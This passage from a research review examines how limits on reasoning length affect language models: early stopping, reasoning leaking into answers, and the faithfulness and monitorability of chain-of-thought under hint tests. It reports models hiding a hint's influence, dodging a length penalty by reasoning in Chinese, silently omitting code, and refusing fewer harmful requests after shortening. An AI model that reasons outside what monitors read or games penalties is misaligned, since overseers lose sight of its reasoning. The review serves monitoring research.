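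Models were generally more accurate the later they were stopped, with a few exceptions. On programming problems, for instance, stopping Magistral late gave slightly better results than letting it finish. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also sorted the AIME problems by how much a model wrote when allowed to finish. For the main models, stopping made almost no difference to accuracy on the problems with the shortest reasoning, but lowered it on those in the middle. Stopping also had little effect on the problems with the longest reasoning, because the models did poorly on those even when they finished. *To Think or Not to Think* likewise found that response length mattered most on questions that a model solves some of the time.

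After an early stop on AIME or LiveCodeBench, the final answers were also often longer than usual, and in some cases ten times as long as after full thinking. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. It is a clear case of displaced reasoning, since the models continued reasoning in their answers after the closing marker ended the thinking block.

Starting the answer in the required format reduced the leakage in mathematics, but it also reduced accuracy, which suggests that the extra text had been helping the models answer correctly. It made little difference in programming, because the models kept reasoning in code comments. In one example, a model had to decide which roads in a network are essential to the shortest route. It stops coding in the middle of a loop and writes comments, such as "Not sure. Let's think again," in which it proposes a rule, tests it on the sample data,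 rejects it and tries again.

Small models were harder to stop. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes gave its answer as instructed and then explained it. In one grade-school problem, Ben is twice as old as Chris, who is 4, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. The model was stopped after spending its thinking on the phrase "times older", and it boxed 12. It then worked through the problem step by step and boxed the correct answer, 24. Its first answer was premature, since it could solve the problem with a few more lines. Leakage was also greater in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B than in the 70B version, and in gpt-oss-20b than in gpt-oss-120b.

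Asking for shorter reasoning from the start did not prevent answers from getting longer when thinking was stopped. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, which asks for very brief notes. When they stopped its thinking at 30%, its answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

These results cover open models because commercial services do not let testers edit a model's reasoning partway through. As a substitute, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and had it write separate thinking and answer fields. Reasoning leaked in this setup too, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it reasons in the usual way.

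### What token counts and monitors miss

Reasoning displaced into the answer is still readable, so it goes unnoticed only when the thinking block alone is measured. Suppose a model normally writes 12,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token answer. If its thinking is forced to end at 1,200 tokens and the answer grows to 5,000, the thinking shrinks by 90%, but the whole response shrinks by only about half, from 12,500 tokens to 6,200. A chart of accuracy against thinking tokens would show the problem as solved in 1,200. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues make this objection to the charts in several model reports, including Nvidia's, which in their view treat answer length as small and roughly constant.

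A safety monitor that reads only the thinking block would see less than a fifth of the text in this example. It could miss the step where the model settled on its answer, which appears a few lines later. Having the monitor read the entire response, including code comments, would fix this. Users may see more of the reasoning than before, since many products show them only the final answer, where some of the reasoning now appears.

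Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models were hiding anything. An outside intervention stopped their thinking, and they continued writing the same kind of text. A training penalty on the thinking block alone would be more worrying, because it could teach models to reason outside the block even when nobody stops them.

### Longer answers for other reasons

Answers can grow for reasons other than displaced reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of problems with checkable answers and open-ended requests such as writing tasks. A second model scored the open-ended responses for quality. On those tasks, the answers grew rapidly during training while the thinking stayed about the same length. The thinking block had no separate limit, so the model did not need to move reasoning out of it.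 Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth to the scoring model, since such models tend to give longer answers higher scores.

Zeng and colleagues corrected this with two deductions. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches its maximum when the gap is 2,048 tokens. The second penalizes the answer's own length once it passes 1,024 tokens. With both deductions, the thinking and the answer grew together, and they conclude that the model was thinking more deliberately.

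The model may also be thinking longer just to avoid the deduction for the gap. A 2,500-token answer after 500 tokens of thinking loses almost the full amount, and the model can avoid that loss by adding 1,500 tokens of thinking without changing the answer. The added text reduces the deduction equally whether it is analysis or padding. Comparing the lengths of the thinking and the answer can reveal a change, but determining whether the added text is reasoning requires reading it or testing whether the answer depends on it.

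### Training on interrupted reasoning

Nvidia found a way to stop the leakage in Nemotron Nano 2, released in August 2025. Before the fix, the model wrote longer final answers when a budget ended its thinking, which Nvidia describes as compensating for the lost thinking. It also sometimes behaved as if the thinking block were still open, and closed it a second time later in the response. The share of well-formed responses, which Nvidia defined as those with exactly one closing marker, dropped sharply at short budgets.

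Nvidia fixed this by changing the training data. It fine-tuned the model in three stages on responses that mostly included full reasoning. In the third stage, it added examples from several subjects in which it had cut the reasoning off abruptly after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and kept the original final answer. About 5% of the post-training data had reasoning shortened in this way. After this training, the longer answers disappeared, and the model produced well-formed responses at every budget tested. Nvidia shows both effects in charts but does not state their size in the text.

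Nvidia's shortened examples teach the model to follow interrupted reasoning with a concise, confident answer, even when the visible text does not support it. Suppose the original reasoning ran to 9,000 tokens and reached the key step at token 6,000. The shortened example shows the first 1,500 tokens, then a correct answer of normal length. On easy problems, those first 1,500 tokens may already contain the solution, so the model loses nothing by stopping there. On hard ones, the examples train the model to guess, or to rely on whatever it can work out without writing it down.

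*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* reports that the shortened examples made the model more robust under different budgets. This is good evidence about format and length, but it doesn't show whether answers after an early stop became better supported. A tester could check by letting the model resume reasoning after a forced answer and counting how often the answer changes.

It is also unclear how widely the fix applies. When Wu, Miroyan and colleagues stopped a later Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano, its reasoning did leak into its answers. This would count against the fix if Nvidia had also trained that model on shortened reasoning. The line break that Nvidia waits for probably doesn't explain the difference, because paragraph endings mattered little for Qwen3-8B. The most direct comparison would be to run Nemotron Nano 2 through the interruption tests.

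### Answering without a thinking block

A budget of zero removes the thinking block, and developers prepare models for this in different ways. In the first stage of fine-tuning, Nvidia removed the reasoning from the responses to about 10% of the prompts so that one model could answer with or without reasoning. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes separate versions of a coding model from the software company JetBrains, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

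Published scores for Qwen3-8B give a rough idea of how much performance is lost when thinking is stopped. Nvidia tested the model with thinking on, and Zeng and colleagues tested it with thinking off.

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 8.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 29.1 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.3 | 20.9 | 48.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.6 | 39.3 | 20.3 |

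The two teams used different settings, so a small gap would mean little, but these gaps are large. The loss is much greater on AIME than on MATH-500, as it was for models trained under tight caps.

A model without a thinking block can still reason by showing its working in the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has no separate thinking phase, scored 41.0% on four mathematics tests, averaging about 750 tokens per response. L1-Max, from the same model family, scored 46.2% with about 720 tokens. At that length, "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" responses differ largely in how the model uses its tokens and where it puts them. A score with thinking switched off therefore does not measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

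### When a prompt asks the model to hurry

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also used a milder form of interruption. They left the thinking block open and inserted a message, written as if by the model, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and promising to finish the reasoning promptly. The model could then keep thinking for any length of time.

On easy problems, most models wrote less and stayed about as accurate. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, some ended their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy fell by as much as 30%. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call this early stopping "panic". They count a response as panic when the model closes the thinking block after using less than 1% of its remaining tokens, or fewer than 300 if 30,000 remain. When they read 50 responses themselves, they agreed with this rule 90% of the time.

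The rates for gpt-oss-20b depended on when the message arrived:

| Reasoning completed before the message | Abrupt endings on AIME | Abrupt endings on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME, abrupt endings were most common in the first third of the reasoning, when most of the work still lay ahead, and rarest at 90%. If most of them occurred because the model had nearly finished, they would be most common at 90%, so many of these answers are probably premature. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to them.

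One of their examples is less clear-cut. The problem is to find the probability that a lottery player who has won some prize has won the grand prize. Before the message arrived, gpt-oss had correctly counted 115 winning draws, only one of which wins the grand prize, and had started to check the total by a second method. It then stopped, repeated the correct count in its answer, and wrote the probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115. The model had completed the main argument but lost the chance to catch a slip.

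The rate of abrupt endings varied widely between models. At the 30% point on AIME, Qwen3-8B ended abruptly in only 3.8% of cases, though the rate rose to 13.1% with Chain of Draft. The rate was 53% for gpt-oss-120b and 31% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In the DeepSeek family too, the larger model shortened its reasoning more and lost more accuracy on AIME. Larger models tend to follow instructions more closely, and the inserted message promised an answer "without delay". Some of the apparent panic may therefore be models following an instruction to answer quickly, which did not mention accuracy.

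This makes the result hard to apply to training. It shows that models can abandon unfinished reasoning when they read that time is short. A generation cap adds no such notice to the text, and a model learns about the cap only through the rewards of rollouts that hit it.

### Forced endings as part of training

Training can also use forced endings. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time when stopped, the rollout earns the reward for a correct answer 30% of the time instead of always failing. This removes most of the advantage of guessing just before the limit, because the forced ending gives the model the same chance to guess. The update still reinforces forced answers that happen to be right, along with the unfinished reasoning before them.

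Khatri and colleagues used this method in ScaleRL, a training recipe based on more than 400,000 processor-hours of experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They stopped the model's thinking at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model would learn to cope with different lengths. This left about 2,000 tokens for the answer.

They compared forced endings with a version of *DAPO*'s soft penalty that applies only to correct answers. The deduction starts at 12,000 tokens and reaches its maximum of 1 at 14,000. Because this version doesn't penalize wrong answers for length, it cannot, unlike the original, reinforce short wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong.

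Khatri and colleagues compared the two by training one model with the full recipe and another with the penalty in place of forced endings, for 16,000 processor-hours each. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy on held-out problems and estimated where it would level off. Three repeats of the full recipe showed that such estimates vary by up to about 0.02. The estimate for the full recipe was about 0.61. Using the penalty instead did not improve on this, and the difference was within that margin.

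The choice between these two methods seems to matter little for accuracy in mathematics. The comparison had no run in which overlong responses were simply cut off and counted as failures, so it does not show that either method beats that plain treatment. It also did not compare where the models put their reasoning, which could differ even between models with the same accuracy, since only one of them had practice at being stopped.

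Forcing the thinking to end did not eliminate truncation either. A rollout in this setup can reach the overall limit only if it writes at least 2,000 tokens after its thinking ends, which is a long answer to a mathematics problem whose working is supposed to be finished. Some of these rollouts may be continuing their reasoning in the answer, and others may be repeating themselves endlessly.

Khatri and colleagues treat the truncation rate as a warning sign. Their initial recipe, which already used forced endings, became unstable after about 3,500 processor-hours, when more than 10% of rollouts were being truncated. With the final recipe, the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. In a much larger model it stayed below 2%, which they attribute partly to better instruction-following. The larger models in the interruption study also tended to leak less. Khatri and colleagues exclude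 the remaining truncated rollouts when calculating the effective batch size, as overlong filtering does. In the ablations by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, truncation could rise when neither the loss nor the baseline counted truncated rollouts. The same may have happened in the initial recipe once answers began to overrun.

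## Whether length pressure makes stated reasoning more or less faithful

A model trained to write less may leave out the part of its reasoning that explains its answer, or it may leave out only filler, which makes the explanation easier to find. Experiments have found both outcomes, depending on how much training shortened the reasoning, which method it used, and what the researchers counted as a faithful explanation. This section covers only part of the research, and most of the experiments it discusses used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

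### Planting a hint

Many of these experiments use a hint test, which has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A keyword search or a second language model checks whether the reasoning in those cases admits the hint's influence.

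The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the influence. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions its influence in 24 of them, the rate is 60%. The test is useful because the researchers planted the influence themselves, so they know part of the true explanation without looking inside the network.

Besides the professor's opinion, Xiong and colleagues used hints such as grading code that seems to have leaked into the prompt, and a message saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the correct answer and may decide whether to use it. A model might mention a professor's opinion more readily than stolen information, so the choice of hint can affect the result.

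The faithfulness rate has two weaknesses. A model's answers to the same question vary, so some switches happen by chance. The rate also excludes answers that did not switch, so a model that credited the hint in every response would score 100%, even though many of those statements would be false.

### Scoring with g-mean squared

A score called g-mean² addresses both weaknesses. In its simplest form, it is the true-positive rate (how often a monitor detects the hint's influence when there is some) times the true-negative rate (how often it reports no influence when there is none). If these rates are 60% and 90%, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

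The full version, which Xiong and colleagues take from earlier work by Guan and colleagues, also accounts for the model picking the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model picks option B 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points, or 80% of the B answers given with the hint. A monitor needs to flag only 80% of those answers for a perfect true-positive rate, and one that flags 60% scores 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

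The true-negative rate combines the rates for responses to the question without the hint and responses that had the hint but gave a different answer. The formula multiplies the two rates and takes the square root. If both are 0.9, the combined rate is 0.9 and the final score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The researchers calculate the score for each question, leave out questions where the hint had no effect, and average the rest.

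The allowance for chance can also distort comparisons between models. If the model in the example already picked option B 30% of the time without the hint, the hint would account for only 40% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% would then have a perfect true-positive rate. So training can change the score by changing which answers a model gives, even if its reasoning is no more open about the hint.

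### Monitorability under three training caps

Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps under each of three generation caps, then ran hint tests in several subjects.

| Training cap (tokens) | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
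| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The tightest cap gave the highest average g-mean². The difference was almost absent on general questions and largest in code, even though training used only mathematics. The longer caps produced slightly more accurate models, so capability alone does not explain why the tightest cap's model was the most monitorable.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a long cap encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor, while a tight cap favours concise and informative reasoning. They did not compare the content of the reasoning to test this. The evaluation limit might also have contributed, because all the models had up to 8,192 tokens in the hint tests, and a model trained to use that many would probably run out more often than one trained to finish within 4,096.

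A third possibility is that a model could score well by staying close to the prompt, which contains the hint, even if its reasoning did little to determine its answer. Xiong and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of monitorability". They examined the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Scores tended to be higher when the reasoning and the answer put more attention on the prompt, and lower when the answer put more attention on the reasoning.

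Shorter reasoning might cause such a shift automatically. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so with fewer reasoning tokens, the prompt can receive a larger share. A tight cap could then raise g-mean² without making the reasoning a better account of how the model reached its answer.

To check their measure, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and tested whether the answer changed with it. Among the Qwen3-4B models, those that scored well on this test also tended to have a high g-mean². For the 1.5B model, the two measures agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions. The check therefore gives weaker support for using the measure on the 1.5B model, which is the one in the cap experiment.

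The result also covers only one small model and one training subject, and the scores have no error margins. The difficulty of the training problems affected the score more than the cap did. With the cap at 4,096 tokens, the average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute the low score to the model rarely answering hard problems correctly, which left it with too few rewards to develop consistent patterns of reasoning.

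### Comparing a cap with two other kinds of length pressure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three training methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. The first was a hard cap of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, with a failing reward for responses that had not reached a correct answer by then. The second was L1, which rewards the model for matching a length stated in the prompt, in this case 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. The third was the Kimi penalty, which favours the shorter responses in each group.

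They first measured faithfulness with the prediction test described earlier, on questions such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will leave a company. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | Hard cap | Kimi penalty | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
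| Qwen3-4B | 32.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. Of the three methods, the hard cap reduced faithfulness the least overall. It shortened the reasoning by 42% in Qwen3-8B and 29% in Olmo3-7B with almost no change in faithfulness. This may be because a cap puts no direct pressure on responses that already fit within it.

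Most of the losses in faithfulness came from models answering less consistently, rather than from their reasoning becoming less informative. If a model answers "yes" to a question on 60% of attempts, nobody can predict a single attempt with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation. Across the 15 cases, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

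The diabetes questions show how this happens. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but that explanation now predicted its answers poorly.

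The hint tests gave a more favourable result. In one, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave models information about a user's preferences and checked whether their reasoning revealed that they had adjusted their advice to please the user. No trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even when its reasoning was 70% shorter. A model may need only a sentence to admit that its answer follows the user's politics, so the admission can remain even in much shorter reasoning.

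The other test added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues prefer a certain option. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. How much the reasoning shrank relative to the original model's mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with the cap, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

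The shortened reasoning hid the remark's influence in two ways. The monitor found that Qwen3-8B didn't mention the remark in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

The models whose reasoning was heavily shortened also lost ability, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 68%, while the capped version scored 91%. A model that can no longer work out a medical case may rely on the remark for different reasons than one that still can but writes less. A useful comparison would pair models with equal accuracy but different reasoning lengths.

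These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who compared trained models with each other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained starting point, so their comparison includes every effect of the training, not only the effect of the limit. A tighter cap could lead to a higher score than a looser one even if training under either cap lowered the score.

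Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with different results. MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on simple artificial tasks.

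### Mentioning a hint or depending on it

The same models can appear more or less faithful after training, depending on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The clearest example involves models from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025). The paper trained two distilled DeepSeek models with the RLOO-LP reward described earlier, which penalizes length on correct answers. It trained separate versions with penalty strengths (α) between 0 and 0.4, for only about 100 steps each.

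The penalty removed much obvious padding. Asked for 1 + 1, the original 7B model wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. The version with α at 0.4 added the two numbers in three sentences. This example is too easy to show what happens to reasoning that determines the answer to a difficult problem.

Arora and Zanette found less faithful reasoning under the length penalty, according to two researchers who repeated the faithfulness test in 2026. The researchers say the original test searched the reasoning for keywords such as "stanford" and "professor". They applied a similar test to the same trained models and got results within the margin of error for all but one model.

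They then replaced the keyword search with a language model that judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased. The two measures differ on responses that mention the hint and then dismiss it. For example, if a response notes that the professor prefers B, adds that the model must think for itself, and then settles on B, the keyword search counts it as faithful but the stricter test does not.

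An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Each column describes 100 answers that switched to the hinted option:

| What the reasoning does | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint and depends on it | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions the hint but disowns it | 40 | 10 |
| Does not mention the hint | 30 | 45 |

In the example, the penalty lowers the share of reasoning that mentions the hint from 70% to 55% but raises the share that depends on it from 30% to 45%. Both measures are accurate. The second, stricter measure is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because reasoning that mentions a hint but denies using it misstates how the model reached its answer if the hint changed that answer. Still, a human reader can learn from such a mention that the hint was there, but not from reasoning that omits it.

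NeuronFeed summarizes another study that counted mentions, using versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B trained to different reasoning lengths. Shorter reasoning mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, but the hints changed the answers almost as often. This agrees with the keyword result. It doesn't contradict the dependence result, because counting mentions doesn't separate reasoning that relies on a hint from reasoning that denies relying on it.

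The two researchers also found quite different rates of faithfulness when they put the hint at the start, in the middle or at the end of the question. They had to try several positions before their results matched the original ones. They used the middle for their main tests because it changed the most answers and was more common in earlier work. Position affects both what the model writes about the hint and which answers switch, so two studies with the same hint may be scoring different sets of questions.

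### How much of the gain comes from shorter responses

The two researchers also trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model with the same penalty. In both, faithfulness by the stricter measure rose as the penalty grew stronger and as training went on. The version of Qwen3-4B with the shortest output generated about 15% as many tokens as the original. Within the range they tested, the gain in faithfulness on hinted general-knowledge questions was roughly proportional to the reduction in length on mathematics problems.

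One possible explanation is that shorter responses were already more faithful before training, and the penalty only made them more common. To test this, the researchers grouped responses by length, calculated the original model's faithfulness rate in each group, and applied those rates to the trained model's response lengths.

Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of short responses and 30% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 45%. If the trained model writes 80% short responses, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 54%. If the actual rate is 67%, the change in length can account for 9 of the 22 points gained, leaving 13 points, or 59% of the gain, unexplained.

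These numbers are invented, but 59% matches the researchers' estimate for the model trained with the strongest penalty in this analysis. At the same length, its reasoning was more likely than the original model's to disclose reliance on the hint. The remaining 41% is consistent with the length explanation but does not prove it.

Responses of equal length may come from different questions, which weakens the comparison. The original model may write 500 tokens only when a question is easy, while the trained model may do so on much harder ones. Comparing the two models on the same questions, as well as at the same lengths, would reduce this problem.

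The researchers could not explain the rest of the gain. They looked for a pattern in the network's activations that corresponded to faithfulness but could not find a reliable one. They also counted how often the models wrote "wait", a sign of reconsidering. Before the penalty, responses that used "wait" more often were more faithful than others of the same length. But the models used it less overall as they trained with the penalty, which should have lowered faithfulness rather than raised it.

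In a second test, they asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input to the answer. They also asked the question in a negated form, to offset any tendency to say yes. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the model trained with the penalty was more likely to report using the hint, even when given the untrained model's reasoning to read.

Both of these tests cover only answers that switched to the hint. A model that had become more likely to credit hints, even when they made no difference, would also do better on these tests. A g-mean² score for the same models would help rule this out, because it also counts false alarms.

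The strictness of the measure cannot explain every disagreement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also did not count a hint that the reasoning used only to check a conclusion it had already reached, yet their Qwen3-4B became less open about medical hints under the shortest target. Their model also lost much of its accuracy under L1, which penalizes missing the target length whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas the 2026 replication applied its penalty only to correct answers and maintained accuracy on AIME 2025. The studies also used different questions, hints and monitors, so no single factor accounts for the opposite results.

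### Shortcuts and unstated omissions

The replication also looked for changes that a hint test would miss. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. There was only one, "independant". Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After training with α at 0.4, it was right in 84%. The difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't.

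In half of the wrong answers, the trained model had checked the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes. It chose this strategy at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed how it planned the task as well as when it stopped. Prompting it to think step by step brought back the word-by-word method. Checking by paragraph reduced accuracy, but anyone reading the reasoning could see that the model was doing it.

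On one programming task, a heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B left out code without revealing this in its reasoning. The model had to move a function out of a class and return all of the revised code. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old function had been and omitted everything after it.

None of the missing code needed changes in the two tasks the researchers examined closely. When they reordered the code so that a later part did need editing, the model's performance recovered completely. The model had mostly skipped text that it would only have copied, but a user who replaced the old file with the incomplete output would have lost working code.

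A second language model could not detect these omissions from the reasoning. The first model may have stopped copying only while writing the answer, after its thinking had ended, so its reasoning may not have left out any plan. The penalty counted tokens in both the thinking block and the answer, which gave the model a direct reason to shorten both. A monitor would have to compare the returned code with the request to catch this kind of omission.

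### Longer reasoning when the model is in use

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, which seems to conflict with the result of the cap experiment. The paper describes 13 evaluations in 24 settings. Some of the evaluations use planted changes like the hints above, and others test whether a monitor can tell which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a task.

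This need not conflict with the finding that a tighter training cap gave higher scores. OpenAI varied how much finished models reasoned, which changed the amount of text but not the weights. Xiong and colleagues trained models under different caps, which produced different weights. Suppose a model trained under a tight cap scores 0.35 with short reasoning and 0.45 with long reasoning, while one trained under a looser cap scores 0.25 and 0.35. Both models score higher with longer reasoning, but the one trained under the tighter cap scores higher at either length.

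The 2026 replication also found that response length and training affected faithfulness separately. Every version of Qwen3-4B was most faithful at about the same response length and less faithful when responses were much shorter or longer. Training with a penalty raised faithfulness across lengths. A developer who wants monitorable reasoning may therefore need to choose the training limit and the finished model's thinking length separately.

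OpenAI argues that limits on reasoning length could threaten monitorability because they give models an incentive to reason less. In two large training runs that OpenAI measured, monitorability rose early and then changed little, but those runs did not compare length limits, so they do not test this argument.

The same work describes two ways to get more readable reasoning from finished models. A developer can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks longer, which can give similar ability and better monitorability but takes more compute. The developer can also ask follow-up questions about the property of interest, such as whether the model used a hint. These questions helped most when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question helped the monitor more than the reply alone, so a check that keeps only the reply would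 lose much of the benefit.

### Safety after shortening

Shortening a model's reasoning can also change its behavior, whether or not it changes how well the reasoning explains that behavior. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models before and after several kinds of shortening, measuring how often they refused harmful requests, carried out harmful tasks that required tools, answered correctly in 29 languages, and recognized questions that the supplied text could not answer. The paper did not test faithfulness in the sense used here.

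The results for Qwen3-8B allow the widest comparison of methods. The first column gives the average reasoning length on harmful requests, and the others are percentages.

| Version | Reasoning tokens | Harmful requests refused | Harmful tool tasks completed | Accuracy across languages | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1, exact target | 553 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
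| L1, maximum length | 505 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| "Be concise" prompt | 880 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| TokenSkip (removes tokens) | 500 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

L1 lowered refusals by about 10 points, although accuracy across languages rose. The amount of shortening does not explain the drops in refusals. TokenSkip shortened the reasoning on harmful requests slightly more than L1 did but lowered refusals by only 3.5 points, and the prompt to be concise lowered refusals even though the reasoning became longer. With 400 harmful requests in the test, differences of three or four points could easily be chance, but the drops under L1 are less likely to be.

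The effect also varied with the starting model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, L1 hardly changed refusals but lowered recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. Testing one safety property on one model can therefore miss a large loss in another property or another model.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two causes. Further training may overwrite safety behaviour the model learned earlier, or shorter reasoning may leave the model less room to consider whether a request is harmful. The first could happen without length pressure, since earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Comparison with a model trained on the same mathematics problems without a length target would help separate the two causes.

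Their preference training shows that shortening reasoning need not reduce safety. They trained models on pairs of responses in which the preferred one was both shorter and better. For one DeepSeek model, this cut average reasoning on harmful requests from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the refusal rate from 71.5% to 82.2%. But the preferred responses may have taught safer behaviour directly, so shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

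The 2026 replication included the control missing here, a version of each model trained on the same problems with no length penalty. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the penalized versions gave more refusals without an explanation and fewer with one. Their compliance rate changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model. The penalty mainly made refusals shorter in that test, which suggests that length pressure alone may not account for the losses under L1.

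## Computation that leaves no trace in the text

If a model's reasoning becomes shorter without losing accuracy, the model may still be computing the missing steps in its activations. Its thinking block would then be an incomplete record, even if it were faithful and readable. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model under different caps, compare which problems each copy can solve without writing out its reasoning, and look for intermediate results in each copy's activations.

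None of the studies below ran that test. Xiong and colleagues varied the cap but measured monitorability, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied several kinds of length pressure but studied only the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) includes one small experiment with a length penalty. The other measurements come from studies that did not vary the training limit, so applying them to caps is an inference.

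### Cutting the reasoning and forcing an answer

The early-answer test measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to answer correctly. The tester cuts finished reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately from what is left, as in the interruption tests of Wu, Miroyan and colleagues. The tester then plots accuracy against the share of reasoning kept.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, ran a version of the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the MATH-500 problems, where full reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens. Where they cut the reasoning off, they inserted a phrase stating that the model had enough information. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, the model still solved over 90% with the first three quarters of that reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter.

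Dropping the second half of the reasoning lost about a quarter of the solved problems, so much of that text was useful, although Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little. Cutting the reasoning also corrected some wrong answers. They attribute this to less overthinking, but a second attempt would have corrected some of those answers by chance.

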